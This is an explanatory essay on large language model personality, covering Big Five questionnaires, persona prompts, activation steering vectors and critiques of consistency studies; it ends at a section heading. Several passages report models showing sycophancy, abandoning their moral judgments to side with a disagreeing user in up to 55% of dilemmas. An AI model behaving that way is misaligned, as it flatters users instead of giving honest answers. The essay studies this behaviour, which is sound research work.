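# Why a language model's personality changes with context, and the case for controlling it inside the model

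## What a language model's personality is and how it can be controlled

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to answer users helpfully, and the resulting model seems to have a character, such as chatty and eager to please, or dry and careful. Researchers in this field call such a pattern in what a model writes or does its "personality". They describe it with the traits that psychologists use for people, without implying that the model has an inner life.

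*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives one account of where the pattern comes from. To predict text well, a model has to predict what particular people and fictional characters would say next, so during its first phase of training it learns to simulate many such characters, called personas. The second phase refines one persona, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. The model can still simulate the others, and will talk like a pirate if instructed to. If this account is roughly right, a model's personality can change because the text it is given helps determine which persona it simulates.

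### The Big Five

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a set of broad traits that psychologists found by looking at which descriptions of people tend to go together. Each trait is a scale with two ends. The table below takes its labels for the ends from *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and its sample statements from the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire.

| Trait | High end | Low end | Sample statement |
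|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | inventive | consistent | "Is original, comes up with new ideas" |
| Conscientiousness | dependable | careless | "Does a thorough job" |
| Extraversion | outgoing | solitary | "Is talkative" |
| Agreeableness | compassionate | self-interested | "Is helpful and unselfish with others" |
| Neuroticism | nervous | calm | "Is depressed, blue" |

The inventory has 44 short statements, eight to ten for each trait, and the respondent rates each one from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). Some statements describe the opposite of a trait, such as "Can be somewhat careless" for conscientiousness. The scorer reverses the ratings for these, so a 2 becomes a 4. The score for each trait is the average of its ratings, and the five scores together make up a personality profile.

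The traits are broad. John (2008), who helped write the inventory, counts at least five components in extraversion alone, including dominance, sociability and positive emotion. Two models could therefore both score 4 on extraversion even if one is bossy and the other is merely cheerful.

### Three ways to measure a model's personality

The easiest method is self-report, which means giving the model the questionnaire. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) did this with 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They presented each statement separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers instead of having it write a reply. They also put short biographies in front of the statements ("I blog about salt water aquarium ownership") and varied the wording of the instructions,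 which gave 1,250 versions of the test. They needed this variety because if a model always gave the same answers, there would be no variation to analyse. As a result, the scores partly reflect how well a model plays the person in the biography. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, gave more reliable and valid results.

Some chat models decline questions about personal opinions, according to *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, a review of the field by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024). Researchers work around this, for example by demanding only a number as the answer or rewriting the statements in the third person.

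A second method scores the model's ordinary writing instead of its self-descriptions, and this score is called the model's trait expression. Researchers have used human readers, word-counting software and trained classifiers for the scoring, and much recent work uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses against a written rubric. Feng and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini to grade trait expression from 0 to 100. They also turn the inventory's statements into scenarios and have the judge grade the model's responses, reasoning that models' self-reports often differ from their behavior. This method is closer to measuring what users encounter, but the scores depend on the judge. If one language model writes the test and a similar one grades it, they may share a stereotype of an outgoing person, so Feng and colleagues also checked their judge against human experts.

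The third method measures how a model behaves in tasks. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether a model gives in to social pressure, a test of how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and a word-association test for implicit bias. They point out that even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and one specific behaviour rarely exceeds about .20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A model whose extraversion score fails to predict its play in a card game may therefore be no less consistent than a person.

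These methods can give different answers about the same model. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models gave stable, coherent self-reports that did not reliably predict their behavior. A claim that a model's personality changed is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure it.

### Persona prompts

The usual way to give a model a personality is with a persona prompt, which is text in the model's input that specifies the character or trait it should show. This text often goes in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that come before the conversation. Wen and colleagues distinguish explicit prompts, which describe the personality, from implicit ones, which give examples of it and leave the model to infer the pattern. Serapio-García and colleagues built explicit prompts from 104 adjectives and used them to set traits at nine levels.

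Prompting takes very little effort and works on any model that accepts text. But the model processes a persona prompt as just more text, along with the user's messages and its own earlier replies, and the prompt's effect can depend on its exact wording.

### Activations and steering vectors

The alternative is to control personality inside the model. A model breaks its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers by adding to them. The numbers at any layer are called the model's activations. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B for its steering experiments, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

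A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Steering assumes that a trait, such as being outgoing, corresponds to a direction in that space, so that moving the point in that direction makes the output more outgoing and moving it the opposite way makes it less so.

To find the direction, researchers produce text that shows the trait and text that doesn't, then compare. In the procedure that Feng and colleagues use, a strong language model first writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (one of each pair calls for the trait, the other suppresses it) and forty questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers half of these questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers record its activations. They keep the other half for testing. Then they subtract:

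v = (average activation over responses that show the trait) − (average activation over responses that do not)

The result, v, is the steering vector. This technique is called "difference of means", and researchers use it for much else besides personality. For example, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) applies it to reasoning models. Subtraction works because it cancels out whatever the two groups share, such as the topic and the English language. But it keeps every difference between them, so if the outgoing answers are also longer, v will partly represent length.

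To steer, researchers add the vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model writes:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the current activation and α is the steering coefficient. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Steering does not change the model's trained parameters.

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose three outgoing responses have activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three reserved ones have (1, −1), (2, −3) and (3, −2). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, −2), so

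v = (5, 2) − (2, −2) = (3, 4)

and the length of v is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

Now the model starts a new reply, and its activation is h = (1, 1). How outgoing is that? The projection of h onto v gives a reading. Multiply the matching numbers, add them up and divide by the length of v:

(1×3 + 1×4) / 5 = 1.4

On the same scale the outgoing average sits at 4.6 and the reserved average at −0.4, so this reply leans slightly to the reserved side of the midpoint, 2.1. Steering with α = 0.5 gives

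h = (1, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (2.5, 3)

and the projection rises to 3.9, well into outgoing territory. With α = 2 the activation becomes (7, 9) and the projection 11.4. No example in either group came anywhere near that value (the highest was 5.4), which gives some intuition for why heavy steering can turn a model's prose to mush.

The toy example is simpler than real models in at least one way, because its two groups separate cleanly along v. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates a case where the two groups overlap considerably along v, even though a differently placed boundary would separate them fairly well. In that case, the projection onto v measures the trait poorly, and there is less reason to expect that pushing along v will produce the trait.

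Coefficients also can't be compared directly between papers, because a coefficient's effect depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. Feng and colleagues use values from −1 to 2, while Bas and Novak go up to 20. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses steering during training, first rescales each vector so that coefficients are comparable across behaviours, and then uses values between −0.3 and 0.3. In the toy example, rescaling v to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and a coefficient of 2.5 then has the same effect as 0.5 did before.

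### Three things that go by the name of inconsistency

Suppose a model scores 3.9 on extraversion on Monday and 3.4 on Tuesday. The drop has at least three possible explanations, and the right response depends on which is correct.

The first is measurement noise, where the score changes although nothing relevant has, perhaps because someone reworded the statements or put them in another order. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) takes a strict view, treating answers that change across equivalent presentations as a sign of statistical artefacts rather than a real psychological phenomenon. People's scores also vary when they retake a test. *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* (2000) pooled 848 estimates of how consistent those scores are and found average correlations between .69 and .76, depending on the trait.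 John gives a mean of .85 for the Big Five Inventory over three months. These figures show whether people keep their rank relative to one another, so they apply only loosely to a single model, but they do rule out perfect repetition as the standard.

Adaptation is different, because the situation has changed and the change in behaviour fits it. Someone who is loud at a party and quiet at a funeral doesn't have an unstable personality. Whole Trait Theory, a framework from psychology, describes a trait as the whole spread of a person's behaviour across situations. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude can be more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical work, but Anthropic wants its character and values to stay stable, including under role-play and persistent pressure.

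Persona drift is a movement away from the default or assigned persona as a conversation gets longer, when nobody has asked for the change and no new situation calls for it. Researchers at Anthropic looked for the directions along which personas vary in three models. In each, the direction that accounts for the most variation has Assistant-like roles such as consultant and analyst at one end and characters such as ghost and hermit at the other. Drift away from the Assistant would then show up as movement along this direction toward the ghost and hermit end.

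A good experiment has to separate the effects of question wording, context, and conversation length. If rewording the questionnaire can move a score by half a point, then a half-point gap between a coding session and a conversation about grief can't be attributed to context. And if the topic changes as the conversation gets longer, adaptation to the topic can't be distinguished from drift over time.

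### The argument in four steps

Papers that propose steering tend to begin with a complaint about prompts. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) faults prompting for surface-level trait expression and sensitivity to wording, and Feng and colleagues call it unstable and inconsistent. To get from that complaint to the conclusion that personality should be controlled through a model's activations (representation-level control), one needs four claims:

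1. A model's personality profile shifts with context.
2. The shift is a fault and not a suitable adaptation to the situation.
3. Better prompting cannot repair it.
4. Directions inside the model carry the trait more steadily than prompts do, and they allow control at an acceptable cost.

These claims are all plausible, but each needs its own evidence. For example, steering might work well even when a better prompt would have achieved the same result with less effort.

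The first claim is the easiest to test. It gains support if scores differ more between contexts than between reworded versions of the same test in one context. The support is stronger if the difference also appears in text that judges rate or in how the model performs tasks. The claim fails if the differences disappear once researchers average over wordings and question orders.

Experiments alone can't settle the second claim, because it depends on a standard for how the model ought to behave. The standard might be what people do in the same situations, what the user or developer asked for, or whether anyone comes to harm. For example, if a persona instructed to be blunt softens towards a user whose father has just died, most people would call that tact, but softening because a user keeps insisting on a false claim is a failure. Evidence that models' personalities mostly shift as people's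 do, or that readers prefer these shifts, would count heavily against the second claim.

The third claim, that prompting cannot hold a trait steady across contexts, is bold because a single prompting method that does so would refute it. Supporting it requires testing strong prompts, with detailed descriptions, worked examples and reminders later in the conversation. Bas and Novak compared steering with a one-line template, "You are" followed by a description of the persona. That is a fair baseline for their purposes, but beating it would be little evidence of how steering compares with the best prompts. The tests also have to run long enough, since *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, warns that a persona which passes a questionnaire may not persist through extended interaction.

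One half of the fourth claim is about steadiness. The same vector and coefficient should produce about the same trait expression across topics, under different personas and late in a conversation. In the toy example, if a change of context lowers the starting projection from 1.4 to 0.4, steering at α = 0.5 adds 2.5 in both contexts. The projections become 3.9 and 2.9, so the gap is still 1.0. Adding a constant amount only raises the level of the trait. To make it steadier, a method has to respond to where the activation already is, as activation capping does by limiting how far a projection can move.

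Steering also has drawbacks. Bas and Novak found that as the coefficient grows, trait expression rises and then falls, while coherence (how intelligible and fluent the response is) and relevance to the question decline throughout. *FATE-5* (2026), which proposes its own method of personality control, reports that stronger control can make dialogue less natural. The acceptable amount of degradation depends on the use, and is higher for a video game character than for a medical adviser. If a trait appears only at coefficients that make the answer incoherent or irrelevant, the claim fails for that trait, however high the trait score. Steering also requires access to the activations, which a customer who rents a model through a text interface normally doesn't have. That customer can only use prompts, whether or not steering works better.

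## Reordering the questions of a personality test

Putting the same questions in a different order is one of the mildest changes of context, and it shouldn't affect the answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) reordered the questions 250 times per model and found that the answers changed. Their project, PERSIST, collected more than two million responses. It bears on step 1, the claim that a model's personality profile shifts with context, mainly because it measures how much answers can change when the only context is the test itself.

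### How PERSIST works

The researchers used the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory and the 27 of the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. One of its statements is "Most people can be manipulated." A model received one statement at a time, with its earlier answers still in the conversation, and had to reply with a single digit from 1 to 5. Then the researchers shuffled the statements and started over. In other experiments they used 100 rewordings of each statement, assigned the model a persona, switched on step-by-step reasoning, or removed the conversation history.

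Most runs used temperature 0. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same answer every time. If a model rates "Is talkative" 4 in one run and 3 in another, the cause should be the different question order rather than random sampling.

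In practice a little randomness remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server's rounding errors depend on how many requests it is handling at once. The problem affects vLLM, the software PERSIST used, but the effect seems to be small. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models an identical 120-question test three times at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B answered every question the same way each time, and Llama 3.1 405B gave consistent answers to 92.5% of the questions. PERSIST also tested both models.

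Temperature 0 also exaggerates small changes in probability. Suppose a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 51% and the answer 3 a probability of 49%, and a new question order swaps those probabilities. Each probability has changed by only two percentage points, but the recorded answer drops from 4 to 3.

Tosato and colleagues give the number of models as 25 in their abstract and 29 in their methods. The methods do list 29, but six of those (two each from the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude families) were used only in the reasoning experiment. That leaves 23 for everything else, which matches the tables that split the models by size. In those tables, 19 models have fewer than 50 billion parameters (the trained numbers that determine a model's behavior) and four have more. The 25 may be these 23 plus the two DeepSeek models. The published charts of the main experiments also include DeepSeek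 V3, which contradicts the methods. The claim that "400B+" models remain unstable is therefore based on one model, Llama 3.1 405B, or at most two.

### What a standard deviation of 0.3 means

Even these largest models have standard deviations above 0.3 on the 5-point scale. The standard deviation here measures how far one model's answers to the same statement typically fall from their average across the runs.

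Suppose a model rates "Does a thorough job" with the test's questions in ten different orders, and answers 4 nine times and 3 once. The average is 3.9 and the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. So a standard deviation of 0.3 can mean that one answer in ten moves by one point. If the answers split evenly between 3 and 4, the standard deviation would be 0.5.

A trait score averages several statements, nine in the case of conscientiousness, so its variation depends on whether they move together. Suppose all nine behave like the one above:

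- If all nine drop to 3 in the same order, the trait score falls from 4 to 3 in that order, and its standard deviation is also 0.3.
- If each statement drops independently of the others, the standard deviation of the trait score is 0.3/√9 = 0.1.
- If each drops in a different order, the trait score is 3.89 in nine orders and 4 in the tenth, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

So if the figure for single statements is 0.3, the trait score may hardly move, or it may occasionally lose a whole point.

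People's answers to single statements are also less steady than their trait scores. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) gave 416 people a similar questionnaire twice, 13 days apart. The typical correlation between the two occasions was .88 for broad traits but .65 for single statements.

Multiplying the standard deviation between people by √(1 − r) converts such a correlation r into points on the scale. Students' neuroticism scores on the Big Five Inventory had a standard deviation of 0.79 in *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, and *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports a two-week correlation of .83 for neuroticism. That gives 0.79 × √0.17, or about 0.33. The estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different samples, but it suggests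 that a person's trait score varies by about as much as a large model's answer to a single statement.

This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the people had two weeks between tests, while the models only had their questions reordered. Reordering seems to have little effect on people. Sandhan and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Schell and Oswald in which human personality scores were robust to question order. Surveys on other subjects suggest the same. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a study of attitudes to affordable housing, found that question order shifted the results of four models, while the shift for human respondents was indistinguishable from zero. However, it did not test whether the models were more sensitive than the people, and the human shift could be real even though it was not clearly above zero.

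Tosato and colleagues also write that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could show up as sudden shifts in behavior, which could be dangerous in medicine or law. But in the invented example, the single answer of 3 is already three standard deviations below the average, and it only means that the model said "neutral" instead of "agree". A model that answered 5 in 99 runs and 2 in the hundredth would have almost the same standard deviation, but its one unusual answer would be stranger. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the individual answers.

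### Which changes make answers more or less steady

One of the clearer results was that larger models varied less. Their scores also moved toward those of an ideal colleague: more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and less neurotic, manipulative, narcissistic and callous, often beyond the normal human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that this shift may partly explain the lower variation. A model that tends to answer 5 can only vary downward, so its answers may look steady because the scale has no higher option.

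Rewording the statements produced about as much variation as reordering them in the 19 smaller models, and more in the four larger ones. The researchers also replaced statements that make little sense for software, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. This made no significant difference to the variation, so unsuitable statements can't be the whole explanation.

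Compared with the default assistant, the answers varied less when the model played a Buddhist monk or a teacher and more when it played someone with schizophrenia. An antisocial persona made no significant difference. Only one of the two misaligned personas was therefore significantly more variable, although the abstract describes "misaligned personas" in general that way. Even for that persona, the erratic answers might be accurate role-play, since disorganized thought and speech are symptoms of schizophrenia. The antisocial persona is the better example of misalignment, so the results give little support to the suggestion that inconsistency could serve as a warning sign of a misaligned model. The monk and teacher results matter for step 3 of the argument because they show an ordinary prompt making answers steadier.

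In most of the models that could reason, answers varied more when reasoning was on, and in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models the variation rose further as the reasoning effort increased. Yet the models generally became more certain of each answer. Tosato and colleagues measured certainty by perplexity, which for a single answer is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and 2 means the answer had a probability of one half. Reasoning can apparently lead a model to a confident 4 in one run and a confident 2 in the next.

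However, reasoning models perform poorly at temperature 0, so this experiment used 0.6 for all models, with and without reasoning, which made their answers partly random. A model that replies immediately makes only one random choice, the digit, while a model that first writes several hundred words makes one at every token, and an early difference can change the rest of its reasoning. Some or all of the extra variation might therefore have appeared even if the questions had stayed in the same order. The finding still matters to anyone who uses reasoning models at ordinary settings, but it is weak evidence about the effect of question order.

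### When earlier answers stay in the conversation

If a model answers each question in a fresh conversation, the order of the questions can't affect its answers. The shuffling experiment therefore measures how much a model's earlier questions and answers influence its later answers. To study that influence separately, Tosato and colleagues gave models reworded questions with and without the conversation history. Including the history made the 19 smaller models' answers vary much more and the four larger models' answers vary less.

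Both effects are highly significant, but the observations must be individual questions rather than models. With four models as observations, a signed-rank test could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, and the paper reports one below 0.001. The results are therefore strong evidence that history steadied these four models, but much weaker evidence about large models in general.

Sandhan and colleagues studied the same influence and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that testing each question in isolation is unrealistic because real conversations have a history. They gave seven models a 120-statement Big Five test with and without conversation history, and varied the instructions, the wording of the statements and the order of the answer options. The table shows the percentage of statements that received the same score under all three versions of each change, first without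 history and then with it.

| Model | Options reordered | Statements reworded | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 → 59 | 72 → 60 | 26 → 21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45 → 91 | 54 → 85 | 53 → 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37 → 41 | 58 → 65 | 46 → 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 → 43 | 28 → 65 | 26 → 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 → 26 | 55 → 51 | 39 → 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 → 36 | 47 → 73 | 13 → 77 |
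| Llama 3.1 405B | 54 → 67 | 54 → 63 | 43 → 43 |

Conversation history helped every model when the options were reordered, and five of seven when the statements were reworded. With new instructions the results were mixed. The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both tested reworded statements, and in CAPE history helped the two large Llama models and slightly hurt the small one, which roughly matches the split by size in PERSIST.

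Sandhan and colleagues think history helps because a model treats its earlier answers as examples to follow. To test this, they replaced every earlier answer with the neutral option, which models normally choose only two or three times in 120. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo then chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. So for some models the consistency is largely imitation, and it would vanish if the first few answers came out differently. When Sandhan and colleagues changed the order of the questions, Gemini and Llama also had unstable profiles, especially with the questions grouped by trait, while the two GPT models stayed steady.

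Consistent answers weren't always coherent, either. Models gave similar ratings to statements that mean the same thing, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others". But they often failed to give opposite ratings to opposites such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". Reasoning was a problem here too. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored 64% of statements identically without history and only 14% with it. Sandhan and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

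They also report that history brings role-played characters closer to human judgments of their personalities, based on tests of 32 fictional characters, including some from *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The improvement is tiny. On their measure of agreement, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 67.9 to 68.7 and GPT-4 Turbo from 68.6 to 68.9. Random answers score 67.4.

### Is the architecture to blame?

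Tosato and colleagues conclude in their abstract that current models "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", but by the end of the paper they write only that models "may lack" them. Even this weaker claim goes well beyond the data.

An architecture is the design of the network, as opposed to its size, its training or the text it receives. To show that the architecture causes the variation, we would want to compare different designs with similar training, or show that nothing else makes a difference. PERSIST did neither, and it found that answers became steadier as models grew and when a model was asked to play a teacher. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological testing of models, credits both scale and training methods with improving consistency. If size, training and prompts can all reduce the variation, the architecture alone seems unlikely to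 be setting the limit.

The idea has some merit. A language model computes each answer from all the text in front of it, so earlier questions can always affect the answer. But they don't have to, since the same architecture lets a model answer "4" to "What is 2 + 2?" after almost any conversation, because training has made that answer overwhelmingly probable. Training may not have made any answer as probable when a model is asked whether it is talkative. Tosato and colleagues themselves point to training data. Their explanation is that models learn to simulate many personalities from the varied text of the internet.

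The word "behavioral" is also problematic, because every measurement in PERSIST is a self-report, and self-reports can differ from behavior. The researchers list this as a limitation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' self-reports stayed steady through long conversations while observers' ratings of their personas fell.

### Noise in the test and change in the model

Newer models look steadier, at least when the test stays the same. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven questionnaires five times in both English and Chinese. The answers were reproducible enough for a classifier to identify the model from a single run with an accuracy of about 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.11 for guessing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a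 Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also reports nearly perfect stability across repeated runs. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), where models stood in for human survey respondents, 23 of 31 repeated their answers at least as reliably as the published figure for real people.

These results don't refute PERSIST, because they come from repeating the same test, while PERSIST varied it. Shao and colleagues asked every question in a separate conversation, so question order could not affect the answers. When they changed the instructions, some scores moved, though GPT-5.4's moved relatively little. They ran the second version more than two months after the first, so model updates may explain part of the difference. Switching between English and Chinese also raised some trait scores and lowered others.

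The details of a test affect its scores, and researchers have begun to design around them. *FATE-5* uses one questionnaire to train its personality control and others to evaluate it, and adds ratings of dialogue. Some steering papers measure the trait from the model's activations. The simplest remedy is to average over many question orders. If a trait score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across orders, its average over 250 random orders has a standard error of about 0.3/√250, or 0.02.

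Variation that averages out in this way is noise in the test, not a change of character, so PERSIST's shuffling results do little to establish step 1. CAPE comes closer, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had clearly different Big Five profiles with and without history. Their profiles held steady when the questions changed order, so the difference is unlikely to come from one particular order. But CAPE shows this shift with context only in self-reports, and the context was 120 questions about the model's own personality, which few users will ask.

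## Self-description against behaviour

PERSIST and CAPE measured only how models describe themselves. Those descriptions matter to users if they are related to how a model acts, which *The Personality Illusion* tested. If they aren't, a shift in questionnaire scores is weak evidence for step 1, the claim that personality shifts with context. The study is also relevant to step 3, the claim that better prompting can't repair the shift, because it tested whether persona prompts change a model's choices as well as its questionnaire answers.

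### How training changes the self-description

The researchers first tested two versions of six small open models: the base version and the instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to act as an assistant. Both versions filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and sticking to goals. Each model answered every question 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

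The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied less, but the paper gives two sets of figures for the drop. Its introduction reports that variability fell by 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, without naming the statistic. A figure caption reports a 60–66% fall in median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a score and the middle score. Both could be right, since measures of spread give different weight to outliers. In a formal test, variance was significantly lower for every trait except agreeableness.

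### From the questionnaire to the card table

Twelve tuned models, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o, then took four tasks adapted from psychology.

The risk-taking task is a card game. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards, some of which win points and some of which lose them. The first losing card ends the game. The model has to maximise its points, and it replies with only the number of cards it would turn over. A higher number counts as more risk-taking.

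The game is a flawed measure of risk-taking because it has a best answer. Suppose 31 cards win 10 points each and one loses 250. Turning another card gains points on average only while more than 25 winning cards remain face down, so the best choice is to turn 6 or 7 cards. A model that chooses 15 may be willing to take more risk or may have misjudged the odds.

In the sycophancy task, the model first reads a moral dilemma and answers yes or no. It then gets the same dilemma with a user's opinion that always contradicts its first answer ("I think this is the more ethical choice"). The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switches to the user's side.

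In the honesty test, the model answers a factual question in one word, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and later rates the same answer again. One score measures how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and another measures how well the two ratings agree. In the social bias test, the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups.

The researchers based their predictions on human studies, which show, for example, that extraverts tend to take more risks and conscientious people fewer. For each model, they tested whether higher scores on a trait went with more or less of each behaviour across the different settings. About 24% of these associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

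The 24% is well above the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the questionnaires may have picked up something. But a self-report is not much use for predicting behaviour if nobody can tell in advance whether a higher score means more of the behaviour or less.

The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, was an exception. Of all its associations, significant or not, 82% ran in the same direction as in humans, and it was the only model whose result was clearly better than chance. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, so the match may improve with scale.

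### What an "agreeable" prompt changed

Next, the researchers gave the models persona prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." In people, agreeableness is associated with sycophancy, so a model playing an agreeable character should act sycophantically more often. The paper's main estimates of the prompts' effect are β = 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and β = 0.03 for sycophancy.

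It would be natural to read these as the amounts by which the scores rose, but they come from a logistic regression that works in the other direction. It takes a score and estimates the odds that the model had the persona prompt. β is the change in the logarithm of those odds when the score rises by one standard deviation, so e to the power of β gives a multiplier:

- For self-reported agreeableness, e^3.95 ≈ 52. One standard deviation more multiplies the odds by about 52.
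- For sycophancy, e^0.03 ≈ 1.03. One standard deviation more barely changes the odds.

The persona can be identified from the questionnaire answers but not from the behaviour. (The paper misreads such a coefficient by taking β = 1.48 for openness to mean that tuned models are about 1.5 standard deviations more open.) Across three styles of prompt, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant in some. A second persona, "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented", raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on the card game.

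For step 3, this means that a developer who writes a persona prompt and sees the right profile on a questionnaire may have changed little else. The result is weaker evidence that prompts can't control behaviour, because the prompts were only one or two sentences long, were built around three adjectives, and didn't tell the model to defer to anyone. A compassionate adviser has no obvious reason to reverse a moral judgment because a user disagrees.

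### Asking about the action itself

In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, asked when self-reports do predict behaviour. They suspected that broad traits were part of the problem. The Theory of Planned Behaviour, from psychology, holds that the best predictor of whether someone will do a particular thing is their intention to do it. That intention depends on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47, compared with .20 at most for a typical broad trait.

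A Big Five item might describe someone as cautious in general, while an item based on the theory would be closer to "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully."

The study ran 11 models through the same four kinds of task. It compared the two types of questionnaire, given either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. It produced variation either by changing the settings (temperature, random seed and a short system prompt) or by assigning one of 30 characters, such as a former Olympic discus thrower. The table gives correlations between self-report and behaviour when the settings varied. Positive numbers mean the two agree in the expected way.

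| Task | Big Five, same conversation (better of two traits) | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .07 | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .06 | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .06 | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.03 | −.59 | −.66 |

The specific questions predicted behaviour far better on the first three tasks, with an average of .40, close to the human figure. On implicit bias the relationship was reversed, and models that endorsed unbiased sorting more strongly made more stereotyped associations. The researchers had expected this because something similar sometimes happens in people.

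Self-reports mostly stopped predicting behaviour when the questionnaire moved to a separate conversation, which is the situation a developer would usually face. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The correlation for the large Qwen model, the exception in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14. Assigning characters made self-reports more repeatable, but it did not give any of the other nine models a clearly positive correlation.

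The Big Five failed to predict behaviour even though the profiles themselves were stable. For most models, the average profile across the 30 characters was close to the average across the settings. But when a model answered the inventory twice under the same settings, its small deviations from that average correlated at only .01 to .10, depending on the trait. The deviations were mostly noise, so they couldn't predict behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* relied on the same sort of variation, which may partly explain why its result was close to chance.

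Human research mostly compares different people, so the closest equivalent is to compare different models. Models with higher neuroticism took fewer risks, as more neurotic people do, but models with higher openness showed more bias, whereas more open people show less. Eleven models are too few to settle whether the human patterns hold across models.

### When the questionnaire changes the behaviour

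The specific questions have an advantage that complicates the comparison. Each set of them describes a policy, such as playing for gains or avoiding losses, and a model that has just discussed a policy may go on to follow it. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and give the average behaviour after each kind of questionnaire:

| Earlier in the conversation | Switched to the user's side | Cards turned over |
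|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five Inventory | 17% | 13.2 |
| Questions about independent judgment (dilemmas) or avoiding losses (cards) | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring when unsure (dilemmas) or seeking gains (cards) | 43% | 18.9 |

Nobody told the models to adopt any of these policies. In the card game, they turned over more than twice as many cards after questions about seeking gains as after questions about avoiding losses. But imitation alone can't explain the models' behaviour, because they yielded less often after questions about deferring than after no questions.

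The second row is the most interesting for the overall argument. The Big Five Inventory doesn't mention moral dilemmas or card games, yet after filling it in, models gave way about a third as often and took more risks. This is better evidence for step 1 than the reordering experiments because the models' behaviour changed. It also gives step 2 some support, because filling in a personality questionnaire is not a good reason to give way less, even if giving way less may be welcome. Implicit bias hardly changed, so the effect depends on the task.

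### Is the model inconsistent, or is the test poor?

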